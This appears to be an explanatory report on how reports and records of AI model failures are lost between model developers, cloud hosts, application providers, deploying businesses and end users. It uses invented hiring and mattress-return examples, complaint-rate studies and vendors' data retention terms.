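# Failure information lost between AI model developers, deploying businesses and end users

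## Who stands between a user and the developer of an AI model?

Many people use AI through products whose makers did not build the underlying model. A model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains a model and offers it to other companies. Those companies build it into tools for hiring, medicine or customer service, which employers, hospitals and shops buy and use on the public. When a tool gives a wrong answer, the person it harms normally complains to the business they dealt with. Whether the developer learns of the mistake depends on what the companies in between notice, keep and pass on.

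In an invented example, a woman applies for a job as a warehouse manager with a CV that lists eight years of experience. The employer screens applicants with an assistant that it bought from a software firm. The assistant summarises and scores each CV, but its summary of hers lists eight months of experience instead of eight years. Her score falls below the employer's cut-off, and she receives a standard rejection letter. The assistant sends each CV, along with the software firm's instructions, to a model that a separate developer trained and a cloud company runs on its servers.

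The applicant is the end user, which here means anyone who types into an application or receives its output. The employer is the deploying business, the software firm is the application provider, and the cloud company is the cloud host. "Upstream" means towards the developer and "downstream" towards the applicant. The wrong summary is a failure, and would still be one if a recruiter had caught it before the letter went out.

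### What each party can see

| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| End user (the applicant) | Her own CV and the rejection | The summary, the score, and perhaps the fact that an AI model took part |
| Deploying business (the employer) | The summary, the score, and her complaint if she makes one | The software firm's instructions to the model |
| Application provider (the software firm) | Its instructions and settings, and the CVs and summaries that pass through its product | The model's training, and what the employer did with the score |
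| Cloud host | Traffic from the software firm's account, in some cases with its content | The rejection, and the reasons for it |
| Model developer | The model's training and test results, and perhaps some logs | The employer, the applicant and the rejection |

Nobody in the table could reconstruct the whole event alone. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe the same division in a customer-service chatbot, where one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it and a third adds filters and company knowledge. Each can generally see and control only the parts it manages. The same problem affects system prompts, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of the user's own text. Several companies in a chain can each add one, and *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each sees only its own. The employer in the example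 might have told the assistant to favour recent experience without knowing that the software firm had already done so.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the point along a supply chain beyond which a party cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with, but beyond that it may know nothing about who is involved or where the data goes. In the hiring example, the chain runs from the developer to the host, the software firm, the employer and then the applicant. If the developer could see only two steps along this chain, it would know of the software firm but not the employer, which receives the complaint.

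A developer with a complete customer list may still know little about what its customers' applications do, and the customers usually lack details of how the developer trained and tested the model. Cobbe and colleagues' "one or two steps" is a rule of thumb, because they reasoned from how companies buy and sell cloud services and did not measure how far particular firms can see.

Attempts to map the chain from outside have similar problems. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) starts from 36 large model developers and uses more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations. Many held several roles at once, and the result looked more like a network than a line. However, public documents omit private deals, and the map is densest around the large developers, so it would tend to miss links such as a contract between one employer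 and a small software vendor.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) attributes companies' failure to warn users of risks mostly to commercial confidentiality, but adds that a company may not realise it has created a risk, or that the risk may arise only when several companies' technologies work together. The paper's argument is about warnings, but the same obstacles also hinder complaints from users to developers.

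### Reports and records

The developer in the example could learn about the wrong summary from someone's report or by finding the exchange in its own records, and these two routes fail at different points.

A failure is reported only if someone notices it. A rejected job applicant may not, because a hiring tool can reject people without useful feedback (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*). If she complains, the employer has to recognise a product fault rather than just a disappointed candidate. The software firm then has to suspect the model rather than its own code, and the host has to forward the report. If half of all cases passed each of these four steps, one in sixteen would reach the developer. That rate is invented, but losses at successive steps multiply, so most reports can be lost without any party behaving badly. The law requires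 some reports, but often to a regulator rather than the developer.

A developer can find failures in its records without anyone complaining, but only if it holds the exchange, which depends on who runs the servers and on the retention terms in the contract. Someone or something must then recognise the exchange as a failure. In the hiring case, the log would contain a CV and a plausible summary. Only a comparison of the two would reveal that years in the CV had become months in the summary, and the log would not include the rejection letter. Records therefore suit failures that are visible in the exchange itself, such as an abusive reply or a refusal to answer a harmless question. For harm that happens later, the developer mostly depends on someone reporting it.

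Researchers usually sort this information differently. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes information about where companies have integrated models, how people use applications, and incidents and wider effects. Hosts usually hold the integration data and application providers hold the usage data, but information about effects may have to come from incident reports or surveys of the people affected. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) keeps the same categories. Both works put activity logs and user feedback together under application usage. This grouping makes sense for a government deciding what data to request, but the two are quite different for a developer trying to discover its own failures, because a log can exist even when nobody has noticed anything to report.

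### Shorter and longer chains

The chain is shortest when the developer runs its own chatbot, which gives it better information about failures but no stronger motive to act on it. Stein and colleagues note that OpenAI is the developer, host and application provider of ChatGPT. If the employer's recruiter had pasted the CV into ChatGPT, a complaint about the summary would have needed to reach only OpenAI, which might also have had a record of the exchange. OpenAI still would not have seen the rejection. Hopkins and colleagues argue that repair may be easier when one firm controls the whole chain, since it knows every component. But they also expect such a firm to find it easier to blame the customer's set-up and to schedule repairs around its own business goals.

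In a slightly longer chain, the application provider calls a model on the developer's servers. Stein and colleagues give the example of Duolingo Max, a language-learning application that used OpenAI's GPT-4. Both companies receive usage data, although customers often expect privacy from whoever runs the model.

Adding a cloud host can cut the developer off from those records. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, sells access to many developers' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer has no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and outputs. According to AWS's *Data retention* page, AWS must keep exchanges with some models for possible human review, but it does not share their content with the developer.

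Cloud hosts like the one in the hiring example are common. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The share had already reached 47% in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). These figures measure revenue rather than conversations, and AWS's terms do not bind Google or Microsoft, so the figures don't show how many Claude failures Anthropic cannot see.

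Chains also lengthen when one vendor's output becomes another vendor's input. Hopkins and colleagues work through an invented hospital case:

- A voice-to-text company updates its model. Overall performance improves, but the new version handles a few medical terms worse when doctors with certain accents dictate them.
- The errors enter patients' electronic records, which a second company's model uses to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.
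- At some hospitals the estimates no longer match the patients' real risk. Doctors respond less promptly to high-risk cases, and several hospitals decline to renew their contracts for the sepsis product.

The hospitals' complaint reaches the sepsis company, which may not know that the voice-to-text company exists. The voice-to-text company may therefore never learn that its update caused the problem.

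Anyone with enough computing power can run a model after downloading its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that once a developer has published the weights, it can no longer observe what people do with the model. Their account has some credibility because Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind it, releases such models itself. If the software firm ran downloaded weights on rented servers, the server company would still process the data, but if the firm used its own machines, no outsider would. The developer would have no records to search and would depend on reports. Tse and colleagues therefore ask developers to monitor effects through "available feedback channels", even for releases they class as broadly acceptable.

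Developers' corrections may also fail to reach users. A company that hosts a model can replace a faulty version for all its customers at once, while a developer that has published weights can only publish better ones and hope that people switch. A developer that sells access over the internet can monitor usage, but Tse and colleagues judge that its view of what customers do with the model "remains narrow".

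### What the developer needs to know, and what it does not

It matters that the developer learns of failures, because only the developer can correct the model that all its customers share. A software firm can rewrite the instructions it gives the model, and some developers let customers adjust a private version. Where the weights are public, others can retrain their own copies, but this doesn't change anyone else's copy.

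The developer is also the only party that could compare failures across all the uses of its model. Nearly 12,000 organisations each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Suppose the model in the hiring example tends to confuse years with months when a document has two columns. The software firm might see this a few times a year and put it down to chance. An insurer's claims tool and a hospital's records tool that use the same model would make the same mistake in their own documents. Cobbe and colleagues describe how applications inherit the flaws of a service they rely on, while customers who notice something odd may struggle to trace its source. A developer that received reports from all three organisations could see the pattern. A large cloud host could compare failures among its own customers, if its terms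 allowed, but it could not retrain the model.

In medicine, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) says that what organisations learn after release must feed into the next version of the model, the product or both. It also warns that data silos may limit monitoring across organisations.

The qualification "the product or both" matters because many failures don't concern the developer. Neumann and Singh list parts that surround a model in a finished application, including system prompts, safety filters and retrieval systems, which fetch documents for the model. In the hiring example, the software that turns a CV into plain text might have dropped a line, or the firm's instructions might have told the model to count only the applicant's current job. The software firm should repair those faults, and a developer that received every such case would have a harder time spotting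 its own. Even for a fault in the model, the developer usually wouldn't need the applicant's name or CV. A description of the page layout, the wrong output and the right one could be enough.

Somebody has to do the sorting, but the software firm, which is best placed to start, sees only its side of the exchange. Some faults belong to no single part. Neumann and Singh point out that certain behaviours may not appear when auditors examine each component in isolation. A sensible local repair can also leave a fault unreported. If the software firm spots the mistake and adds an instruction to check every date twice, its customers get better summaries and it has little reason to tell anyone upstream, while the insurer and the hospital still have the fault.

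## What happens to a complaint about an AI application?

Most complaints about an AI application probably never reach the company that trained the model, and the people who don't pass them on usually have a sensible reason. In an invented example, a customer asks an online shop's chat assistant how long she has to return a mattress she has unwrapped. A table on the shop's policy page allows 60 days for sealed mattresses and 30 for opened ones, but the assistant tells her 60. On day 45 the shop refuses the return. She complains, and a support agent reads the chat, apologises, takes the mattress back, refunds her and closes the ticket under "returns". The agent has done the job well, but nobody has recorded that an AI model may have misread a table.

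The developer would have heard about the case only if the agent had logged it as a fault in the assistant, and both the shop and the software firm that supplied the assistant had passed it on. The table below uses invented rates to show what would happen to 10,000 failures along this route.

| Step | Invented rate | Failures left |
|---|---|---|
| The application fails | | 10,000 |
| The user notices | 50% | 5,000 |
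| The user complains to the business | 10% | 500 |
| Support staff log the complaint as an AI fault | 30% | 150 |
| The business escalates it to the application provider | 20% | 30 |
| The application provider passes it to the model developer | 10% | 3 |

In the table, users complain about 500 of 10,000 failures, and the companies pass only 3 of those complaints on to the developer. If the companies forwarded every complaint, the developer would receive 500. If users instead noticed and reported every failure, but the companies still forwarded the same share, the developer would receive only 60.

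The calculation gives every failure the same chance at each step. In practice, an obvious and expensive failure is more likely to get through every step, so the three that arrive would not be representative of the 10,000. Researchers have measured the users' steps fairly well, and older work on shops and manufacturers gives some guide to the rest.

### Noticing the failure

*Consumer Response to Unsatisfactory Purchases* (Best and Andreasen, 1977) analyses telephone interviews from early 1975 in which 2,419 people described their experience of 34 kinds of product and service. It excludes defects that a buyer could hardly detect, such as poor crash protection in a car, a harmful substance in food or an unnecessary operation, so its figures do not cover the first loss in the table.

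Even when buyers could detect a defect, they were slower to mention the subtle ones. Buyers who had already called their purchase unsatisfactory made 73% of all mentions of total breakage, but only 38% of mentions of poor design. The other mentions of poor design came from satisfied buyers when the interviewer asked how the purchase could have been better.

A fluent wrong answer is more like the unnecessary operation than the broken toaster, because people often ask a question when they don't know the answer and so may not notice the mistake. The mattress buyer found out only when the shop refused her. Users' ratings of chatbots fit this pattern. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) analyses a chatbot whose users could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. About 86% of the thumbs-down went to replies that users called nonsensical or off topic,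 which anyone can spot without knowing the right answer. A rate of 50% may be reasonable for garbled or rude replies, but it is probably much too high for factual errors that are hard to notice.

Some groups also report fewer problems than others. In Best and Andreasen's interviews, households of the lowest socioeconomic status reported problems other than price with 15.8% of their purchases, compared with 21.6% for the highest. Best and Andreasen thought it more likely that poorer households expected shoddy goods or felt powerless to object than that they were buying better goods. If the same holds for AI applications, failures that mainly affect poorer users will be underrepresented in complaints.

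### Deciding to complain

Pressing a thumbs-down button is about the easiest way to complain, but people rarely do it. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 professional programmers who used an internal coding assistant at Google over nine weeks. The programmers rated roughly 200 answers in about 36,000 turns of conversation, or 0.6%. The researchers attributed this to a lack of motivation to interrupt one's work.

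The researchers then used a language model to look for satisfaction or frustration in what the programmers typed next. It labelled about 7% of turns, roughly 2,500, as negative. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand and agreed with 85% of the negative labels. Even if all 200 ratings had been thumbs-down, there would have been about eight for every hundred negative turns, so the hypothetical rate of 10% is not especially pessimistic. This comparison is rough because a programmer who corrects the assistant may only be refining a request.

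Other studies give very different rates, partly because they count different things:

- In a commercial search engine that displayed direct answers to questions, users sent feedback on fewer than one answer in 100,000, according to *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering* (2020). Negative feedback outnumbered positive by about 17 to 1.
- In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, 31% of users gave at least one rating, but they rated under 5% of the chatbot's messages. These users had agreed to share their data, and may have been keener to help than most.
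- In a survey of 526 people for *Constraining Participation* (2024), 400 answered the question for people who had used a chatbot's thumbs buttons, and 152 answered the one for people who had written a comment.

So most people may have pressed the button at some point while almost every failure goes unrated. For a developer trying to learn about a particular failure, the relevant rate is the one per answer. A thumbs-down alone also carries little information, since it doesn't include the answer the user expected.

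Users also object within the chat itself. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) describes an automated search for feedback in the text of chatbot conversations. The search found feedback in 454 of 1,000 conversations from one public collection and 485 of 1,000 from another. The samples left out conversations with only one exchange, in which a user has no chance to react. When a customer types "no, that's wrong" to a chatbot, a person will learn of the complaint only by searching the records.

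People complain more readily when a failure causes them a loss. Best and Andreasen's respondents took no action on 60% of the problems they noticed. Excluding complaints about price alone, they complained about 72% of problems with dentures and hearing aids but only 14% of problems with cosmetics. They also complained more when the facts were plain. Among buyers who had called a purchase unsatisfactory, 66% complained about obvious faults, such as a breakage or a wrong delivery, and 42% about matters of judgement, such as design or workmanship. Best and Andreasen suggest that a buyer can simply show the seller an obvious fault, while a seller can dispute a matter of judgement or blame the buyer. The mattress buyer had a saved chat and a refused return, so her case was unusually strong. Someone who feels that an assistant's summary of her medical history gave the wrong impression has much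 less evidence.

People can also learn from experience not to complain. In *Common Assumptions That Are Barriers to Service Improvement*, Goodman (2009) reports that customers who stayed silent increasingly said complaining would do no good. Chatbot users may have reason to believe the same. Of the 152 people in *Constraining Participation* who had written comments, only 17 rated the follow-up they received, which suggests that the rest received none.

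### Finding somewhere to complain

An unhappy user can write to the business, post a review in an app store or complain on social media. The model's developer is a less obvious choice because the user may not know its name. Best and Andreasen expected people to complain less about products than services because it can be unclear whether the shop, the distributor or the manufacturer is at fault. With a service, it is normally whoever performed it. As they expected, their respondents complained about 48% of problems with services and 40% of problems with products, although other factors may also have contributed to the difference. An AI application feels like a service from one company but has a hidden chain of suppliers, as a product does, so users may complain readily but to the wrong company.

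App stores hold many complaints about AI. *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications* (2022) lists poor accuracy, missing functions and crashes as the three main sources of negative reviews, with crashes third at 16%. *What Users Value and Critique* (2025), a larger analysis, sorted comments on AI features into 18 positive and 15 negative topics, and the five largest topics in each group made up most of the feedback. Anyone looking for reports of rare faults therefore has to pick them out from many more complaints about a few common problems.

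Reviews also mix model failures with ordinary software problems. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examines five AI companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner. The researchers searched Google Play for reviews that matched particular behaviours and read the 20 closest matches for each. Performance problems such as freezing and crashing came up most often, and users commonly wrote negative reviews to get technical support quickly. The sample was too small and selective to show how common each complaint is. The application provider is the right recipient for a report that the app freezes, but if most reviews are of this kind, its staff will tend to read the others as ordinary software problems too.

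### What manufacturers hear from shops

Shops and manufacturers have had this problem for decades. Customer Care Measurement & Consulting's *Why Revolution in Corporate Complaint Handling Has Failed* (2017) traces the research to 1974, when Virginia Knauer, President Nixon's consumer adviser, commissioned a study of how companies handled complaints. The work went to a research firm, Technical Assistance Research Programs (TARP), whose figures still appear in books on customer service.

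Two U.S. Office of Consumer Affairs publications seem to conflict on how often consumers complain. *Consumer Complaint Handling in America* (1979) reports that 69% of households with a consumer problem had complained about their most serious one. But *Consumer Relation Facts for Business* cites TARP for the claim that for every complaint to headquarters, another 26 customers have problems, which would mean headquarters hears from fewer than 4% of customers with problems.

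Both figures can be true because the 69% includes complaints to anybody, about problems on which many households stood to lose an average of $142, while the lower figure counts only complaints that reached headquarters. A Complaint Is Gift's *In the Mind of the Complaining Customer* explains the difference with another set of TARP figures. Between 1% and 5% of dissatisfied customers complain to management or headquarters, about 45% complain to front-line staff, and the remaining half leave without complaining.

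Goodman's *Study Shows Retailers And Store Brands Deliver A Lower CX* reports on 8,500 American consumers surveyed in December 2023 about groceries from five large manufacturers. Of those who had a problem, 26% complained about their most serious one. Of those who complained, 57% went to the shop and 27% to the manufacturer. Multiplying 26% by 27% gives 7%, so manufacturers heard of about one in 14 of these problems, which is within Goodman's range of one in 10 to one in 16.

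Customer Care Measurement & Consulting found a higher rate in a 2020 survey of 1,026 people, where about 60% of those with a serious food problem complained to someone. A third of the complainers went to the shop, and the firm says the manufacturer never hears about those complaints. The difference may be partly because the 2023 survey included many grievances about prices and shrinking packages, which people complained about least.

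These ratios vary widely. Goodman mentions companies where 200 customers had a problem for each one who contacted headquarters, and a few where the figure was 2,000. Goodman was a vice chairman of TARP, which advised businesses on complaints, and such companies benefit from the belief that most problems go unreported. But Best and Andreasen, who had no such business to promote, also found that most problems went unreported.

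Complaints about AI applications probably reach the model developer less often than the grocery figures suggest. A cereal box carries the manufacturer's name and often a telephone number, which the manufacturer wants people to use. An AI assistant usually carries the name of the shop or software firm that offers it. Users can sometimes report a problem directly to the model developer, but only if they know which model they were using.

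### At the support desk

Support desks try to settle complaints quickly. The National Performance Review's *Serving the American People* (1996), a US government study of how leading organisations handled complaints, found that settling a complaint at the first contact cut its cost by at least half. It advised managers to give front-line staff the power to do this. The agent who took back the mattress did what the study recommended.

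The same study recommended that organisations record and classify every complaint in a central database and look for root causes, so a complaint can be settled quickly without losing the information. That depends on whether the agent's form has an entry for "the assistant gave a wrong answer" and whether the agent has any reason to choose it. In the mattress case, "Returns" was an accurate label and the one that got the refund processed.

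Many complaints end at the shop with a refund or replacement. In a survey by Consumer NZ, a New Zealand consumer organisation, 28% of people with faulty products got a replacement, 16% a refund and 13% a repair. Shops referred only 6% to the manufacturer or supplier, and Consumer NZ objected even to those referrals, because buyers there have the right to deal only with the shop. This right spares customers from having to pursue the manufacturer, but the manufacturer then depends on the shop to pass on information about faults. A customer complaining about a shop's AI application is in much the same position. She shouldn't have to find out who trained the model before she can return a product, so the shop or its software supplier would have to tell the developer about the problem.

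Staff may also be unable to tell a model fault from a product fault. The agent can see that the assistant wrote 60 days and the policy allows 30. The model may have misread the table, but the software could also have fetched last year's policy, or the shop could have instructed the assistant to quote the longest return period. These causes look identical from the chat alone, and even engineers with better access find them hard to diagnose.

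Trained researchers find such sorting difficult too. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, had two people independently assign 874 published AI incidents to categories of failure. After practising on two rounds of 50 incidents and discussing the results, the pair reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. That is a good score, but support agents have no practice rounds and must work while other customers wait.

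The incidents also show that outside reports mostly describe symptoms. About half involved unreliable model behaviour. The researchers could link only 0.5% to the model's original training data, although developers in the same study rated faults in that data among their most important concerns. Gao and colleagues attribute the low number to the database's focus on what users experience. A user can see a false or biased answer but not the training documents that may have caused it.

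Admitting a fault is also risky, because a lawyer or journalist might later obtain a ticket saying that the shop's assistant misled a customer. According to Customer Care Measurement & Consulting, companies once tended to hide from complaints and litigate over who was right, but many now try to please the customer instead. This makes a refund more likely, but a company can pay one without identifying what caused the problem.

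Businesses can also have a financial incentive to pass complaints to their suppliers. According to CustomerThink's *CPG Study*, some retailers, including Tesco in Britain, charge the manufacturer a penalty for each complaint they receive. This gives the retailer a strong reason to count complaints and attribute them to the right supplier, and perhaps to attribute too many. Whether a business has a similar incentive to report AI faults depends on its contract with the AI supplier.

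### At the application provider

If the shop does escalate the case, it reaches people who build products on models trained by others. Gao and colleagues interviewed 16 of these practitioners and surveyed 86. Most worked on general software rather than on systems where a failure could kill someone. Survey respondents rated how often they used eight practices for dealing with AI failures, from 1 (never) to 4 (a critical priority).

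Collecting users' feedback about failures ranked last among the practices, and 12.8% of respondents never did it. Its average score of 2.86 was modestly below the 3.25 for the top practice, checking the quality of datasets. Most respondents do collect some feedback, for instance by reading app-store reviews. But Gao and colleagues note that developers often see user feedback as someone else's job, outside software engineering. Even open-source developers who ran whole projects alone sometimes released software "as is" and rarely looked at feedback afterwards.

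When application developers do learn of a failure, they can often fix it in their own product. One interviewee described changing the prompt to stop a model from saying unwanted things. Others filtered the outputs, retrained a copy of the model on better data or switched to another model. In the mattress case, the software firm could add an instruction to check whether the item has been opened. This would satisfy the shop within the hour, and reporting the failure to the model developer would only add work.

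A developer also loses information about failures when a customer switches models. Best and Andreasen use "exit" to mean changing brand or seller rather than complaining, and exit was the only response to 6.4% of the problems in their survey. If the software firm moves to a competitor's model, the first developer sees its revenue fall but may never learn that a misread table was the reason.

Trust in a large supplier may also discourage reports. Half of the interviewees relied on the companies that supplied their models and data to guard against failures. One said of choosing Meta's models that "you don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". People with this attitude could easily assume that the supplier already knows about its model's faults, although Gao and colleagues did not ask about that.

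Even a careful provider would struggle to write a useful report. In the survey, 87% agreed that the difficulty of seeing inside models was a challenge, and more than 80% said the same of staff shortages. Gao and colleagues also describe how hard it is to reproduce a failure. A model can answer the same question differently the next time, so the software firm might ask about the mattress ten times and get the right answer every time. An engineer may then reasonably decide there is nothing to report.

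None of the practices the researchers identified in the interviews involved reporting a fault to the model's developer. This is only weak evidence that such reporting doesn't happen, because the published sample questions are about the practitioners' own products, not their contact with suppliers. Most of the interviewees were also recruited through Hugging Face, a website where people download models, and someone who has downloaded a model may have no account manager to write to. Companies that pay for access to a model over the internet might report more faults. Even so, practitioners who talked for about an hour about finding and handling failures apparently did not treat reporting them to the model's developer as a normal part of the work.

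### The case for filtering

A developer would not want every complaint. If each of Anthropic's nearly 12,000 largest customers forwarded one complaint per working day, many of those complaints would concern crashes, billing or the customer's own instructions to the model. Goodman estimates that customers cause about 20% of their own dissatisfaction, for example by ignoring directions.

User feedback on AI answers is noisy but still informative. Nam and colleagues point out that a user may be annoyed by a correct answer that they don't understand, or pleased with a plausible wrong one. One of Gao and colleagues' interviewees said that disputes over whether an output was wrong could take months to settle. But in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, three independent raters judged a sample of messages and called those that users had disliked "good" much less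 often than the rest. Someone close to the product can make the feedback more reliable by removing the obvious mistakes.

Once an engineer has a clear example of a fault, duplicate reports add almost nothing about how to repair it, but their number may be the most useful fact available for deciding which fault to repair first. A filter that deletes duplicates without counting them loses that information. When each business sees only one case, nobody in the chain knows that it was a repeat.

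A second invented example shows how much depends on the count. Suppose a model makes a particular mistake once in every 100,000 answers, and 200 businesses each use it for 50,000 answers. Together they serve 10 million answers, so the mistake occurs about 100 times. Each business expects 50,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.5 cases. If the mistakes fall at random, the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events, gives the chance of each outcome:

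- No cases: e^(−0.5) ≈ 61%, or about 121 businesses.
- Exactly one case: 0.5 × e^(−0.5) ≈ 30%, or about 61 businesses.
- Two or more cases: the remaining 9%, or about 18 businesses.

More than nine in ten businesses therefore see the mistake at most once, and a manager who sees a single odd answer in 50,000 can reasonably call it a fluke. This also assumes that the business learns of every case. At the noticing and complaint rates from the first example, the 100 mistakes would produce only five complaints. If those complaints were spread at random over 200 businesses, there is about a 95% chance that no business would receive more than one.

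If all five complaints reached the developer, its staff would have five descriptions of the same mistake from unconnected companies, which is a good reason to investigate. But with all the rates in the first example applied, the developer could expect only 0.03 reports, or about one in every 33 periods of this length. Its staff would then have no other reports to compare that one with.

Faults are often spread unevenly across businesses. If the model misreads only tables with a certain layout, the few businesses that use that layout will see many cases and the others will see none. The affected businesses are more likely to notice a pattern, but also more likely to blame their own tables and redesign them.

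A firm between the developer and the deploying businesses can pool some of the reports. If all 200 businesses had bought their assistant from the same software firm and forwarded their complaints to it, that firm would hold the five reports and could send the developer one well-documented case. If they had bought from 200 different firms, the developer or a shared cloud host would have to pool the reports.

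## What can the developer see in its own records?

A developer that hears few complaints could still look for failures in its own records of what its model wrote. OpenAI and Anthropic normally keep business customers' exchanges for about a month, mainly to catch people who misuse their models, and both let some customers opt out. Both revised their terms during 2026, and under the newest arrangements the customer stores the exchanges while the developer's software scans them. Even a developer that kept every exchange could miss most wrong answers, because its monitoring is designed to detect dangerous use and wrong answers often look just like right ones.

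### What developers keep by default

Application providers usually reach a model through an API, a connection that lets their software send text to the model and receive its answer. OpenAI stores two kinds of data from this traffic. One is abuse monitoring logs, which can contain prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers that check them. OpenAI uses these logs to help enforce its usage policies and reduce harmful uses of AI. It keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

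OpenAI also stores "application state", the data that a feature needs in order to work. How long this lasts depends on the feature:

- The Responses API, a standard way to get answers from a model, stores them for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off.
- A conversation saved through the Conversations API stays until the customer deletes it.
- The transcription service, which turns speech into text, stores nothing, and its traffic doesn't enter the abuse monitoring logs either.

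The transcription exception would matter in Hopkins and colleagues' hospital case, where an updated voice-to-text model transcribed some medical terms incorrectly. If the voice-to-text company had built its product on OpenAI's transcription service, OpenAI would have had no recording or transcript to check, even under its default terms.

Anthropic's documents are less consistent about whether it keeps conversations by default. Its *API and data retention* says it doesn't keep their content by default, except for its most capable models. But the same document calls 30-day retention "standard", and Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* mentions API customers that "already retain data for 30 days". When Anthropic introduced a 30-day rule for its most capable models in June 2026, it told customers without a zero-retention arrangement that nothing would change for them. These statements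 fit together best if Anthropic ordinarily keeps exchanges for 30 days. It may keep an exchange for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag it.

Some failures take longer than 30 days to surface. If the mattress buyer asked the shop's assistant about returns on day 5, a 30-day log of its answer would disappear on day 35, ten days before the shop refused her. Even if the shop sent the developer an accurate complaint on the day it refused her, the developer could not look up the exchange and would need the shop's copy.

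### Customers who opt out

OpenAI offers two ways to keep content out of its abuse monitoring logs, and customers need its approval for either. Modified Abuse Monitoring removes prompts and responses from the logs but leaves storage features working, so the Responses API may still keep an answer for 30 days. Zero Data Retention (ZDR) removes the same content from the logs and also turns off that storage, even if the customer's software requests it. Under both, the customer becomes responsible for ensuring its users follow OpenAI's policies.

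Some data remains even under ZDR. Certain features, such as file storage, cannot work without keeping data, and OpenAI's ZDR terms don't cover them. OpenAI also keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report such material. The logs may also contain classifier results, since both options exclude only "customer content". If so, OpenAI could count how often a classifier flagged content but not see why.

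Anthropic's older version, which it now calls Legacy ZDR, works much the same way. Customers request it from the sales team, and Anthropic then doesn't store their prompts and responses after returning the answer. Flagged exchanges are again an exception. Customers can also have data stored by accident, because Anthropic generally doesn't block them from using features that need storage. For instance, if a software firm with a ZDR agreement submits a batch of CVs for overnight processing, Anthropic stores them for 29 days.

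Under ZDR, the developer's software can still examine an exchange as it happens. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's existing safety systems check each interaction from ZDR customers individually. But the developer cannot reopen an exchange when a complaint arrives later, or compare it with similar exchanges from other customers.

The missing records probably aren't a random sample. Banks, law firms and health companies have the strongest reasons to ask for ZDR, and a wrong answer can be especially harmful in their work. Storage location also affects which records are missing. A customer that wants OpenAI to store its data outside the United States must first get approval for ZDR, Modified Abuse Monitoring or, in Europe, one of their newer variants. A European application provider that wants European storage will therefore often leave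 no readable content in OpenAI's ordinary logs.

Privacy rules don't always require deletion, however. Anthropic offers a separate arrangement for organisations covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law. This lets Anthropic store patients' data if it applies safeguards such as encryption, access controls and audit logs. A clinic that chose this arrangement over zero data retention (ZDR) could meet its legal duties and still leave Anthropic with a record of some exchanges.

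### What the developer may do with stored data

A developer may search the customer data it holds only for permitted purposes. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Under Article 28, a processor may use the data only on the controller's documented instructions. In the hiring example, the employer would normally be the controller of the applicant's CV. The software firm would be the employer's processor, and the developer would be a further processor working for the software firm.

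Anthropic describes itself as the data processor for customers who use its API directly. Suppose one of its engineers wanted to search an employer's stored CVs to find out whether the model confuses years with months. If the contract allowed Anthropic to store the CVs only to provide the service and detect misuse, the search would serve a new purpose and the employer would have to agree to it. If the engineer searched without that agreement, Anthropic would be a controller for that search under the GDPR and would need its own legal basis.

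This rule protects the applicant, who sent her CV to an employer and may not know that an AI company received it. The employer could still instruct its suppliers to allow the search. The rule covers only personal data, so it would not apply to a chat about mattresses that identified nobody. OpenAI and Anthropic go further in their own terms, promising not to train models on business customers' data without permission, whether or not the data is personal. Customers can agree to share more, and some contracts provide for that.

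### Records in another company's cloud

Whether a cloud host cuts the developer off from the records, as Amazon Bedrock does, depends on the particular service as well as the host, since Amazon and Google each offer Claude in two ways. Anthropic lists the data processor for each route:

| How the customer reaches Claude | Data processor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic |
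| Amazon Bedrock | AWS |
| Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic |

If a software firm buys Claude through Amazon's cloud, either AWS or Anthropic could hold its records, depending on which service the firm chooses.

When the cloud host is the data processor, a stricter retention rule doesn't add to the developer's own records. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires customers on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform to turn on retention before they can use the most capable Claude models, but the retained data stays with Amazon or Google.

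When other companies download a model's weights and run the model on their own machines, the developer has no records of that use. A company running the model may keep thorough logs, but the developer may not know that the company exists or has logs worth requesting.

### The 2026 dispute over retention

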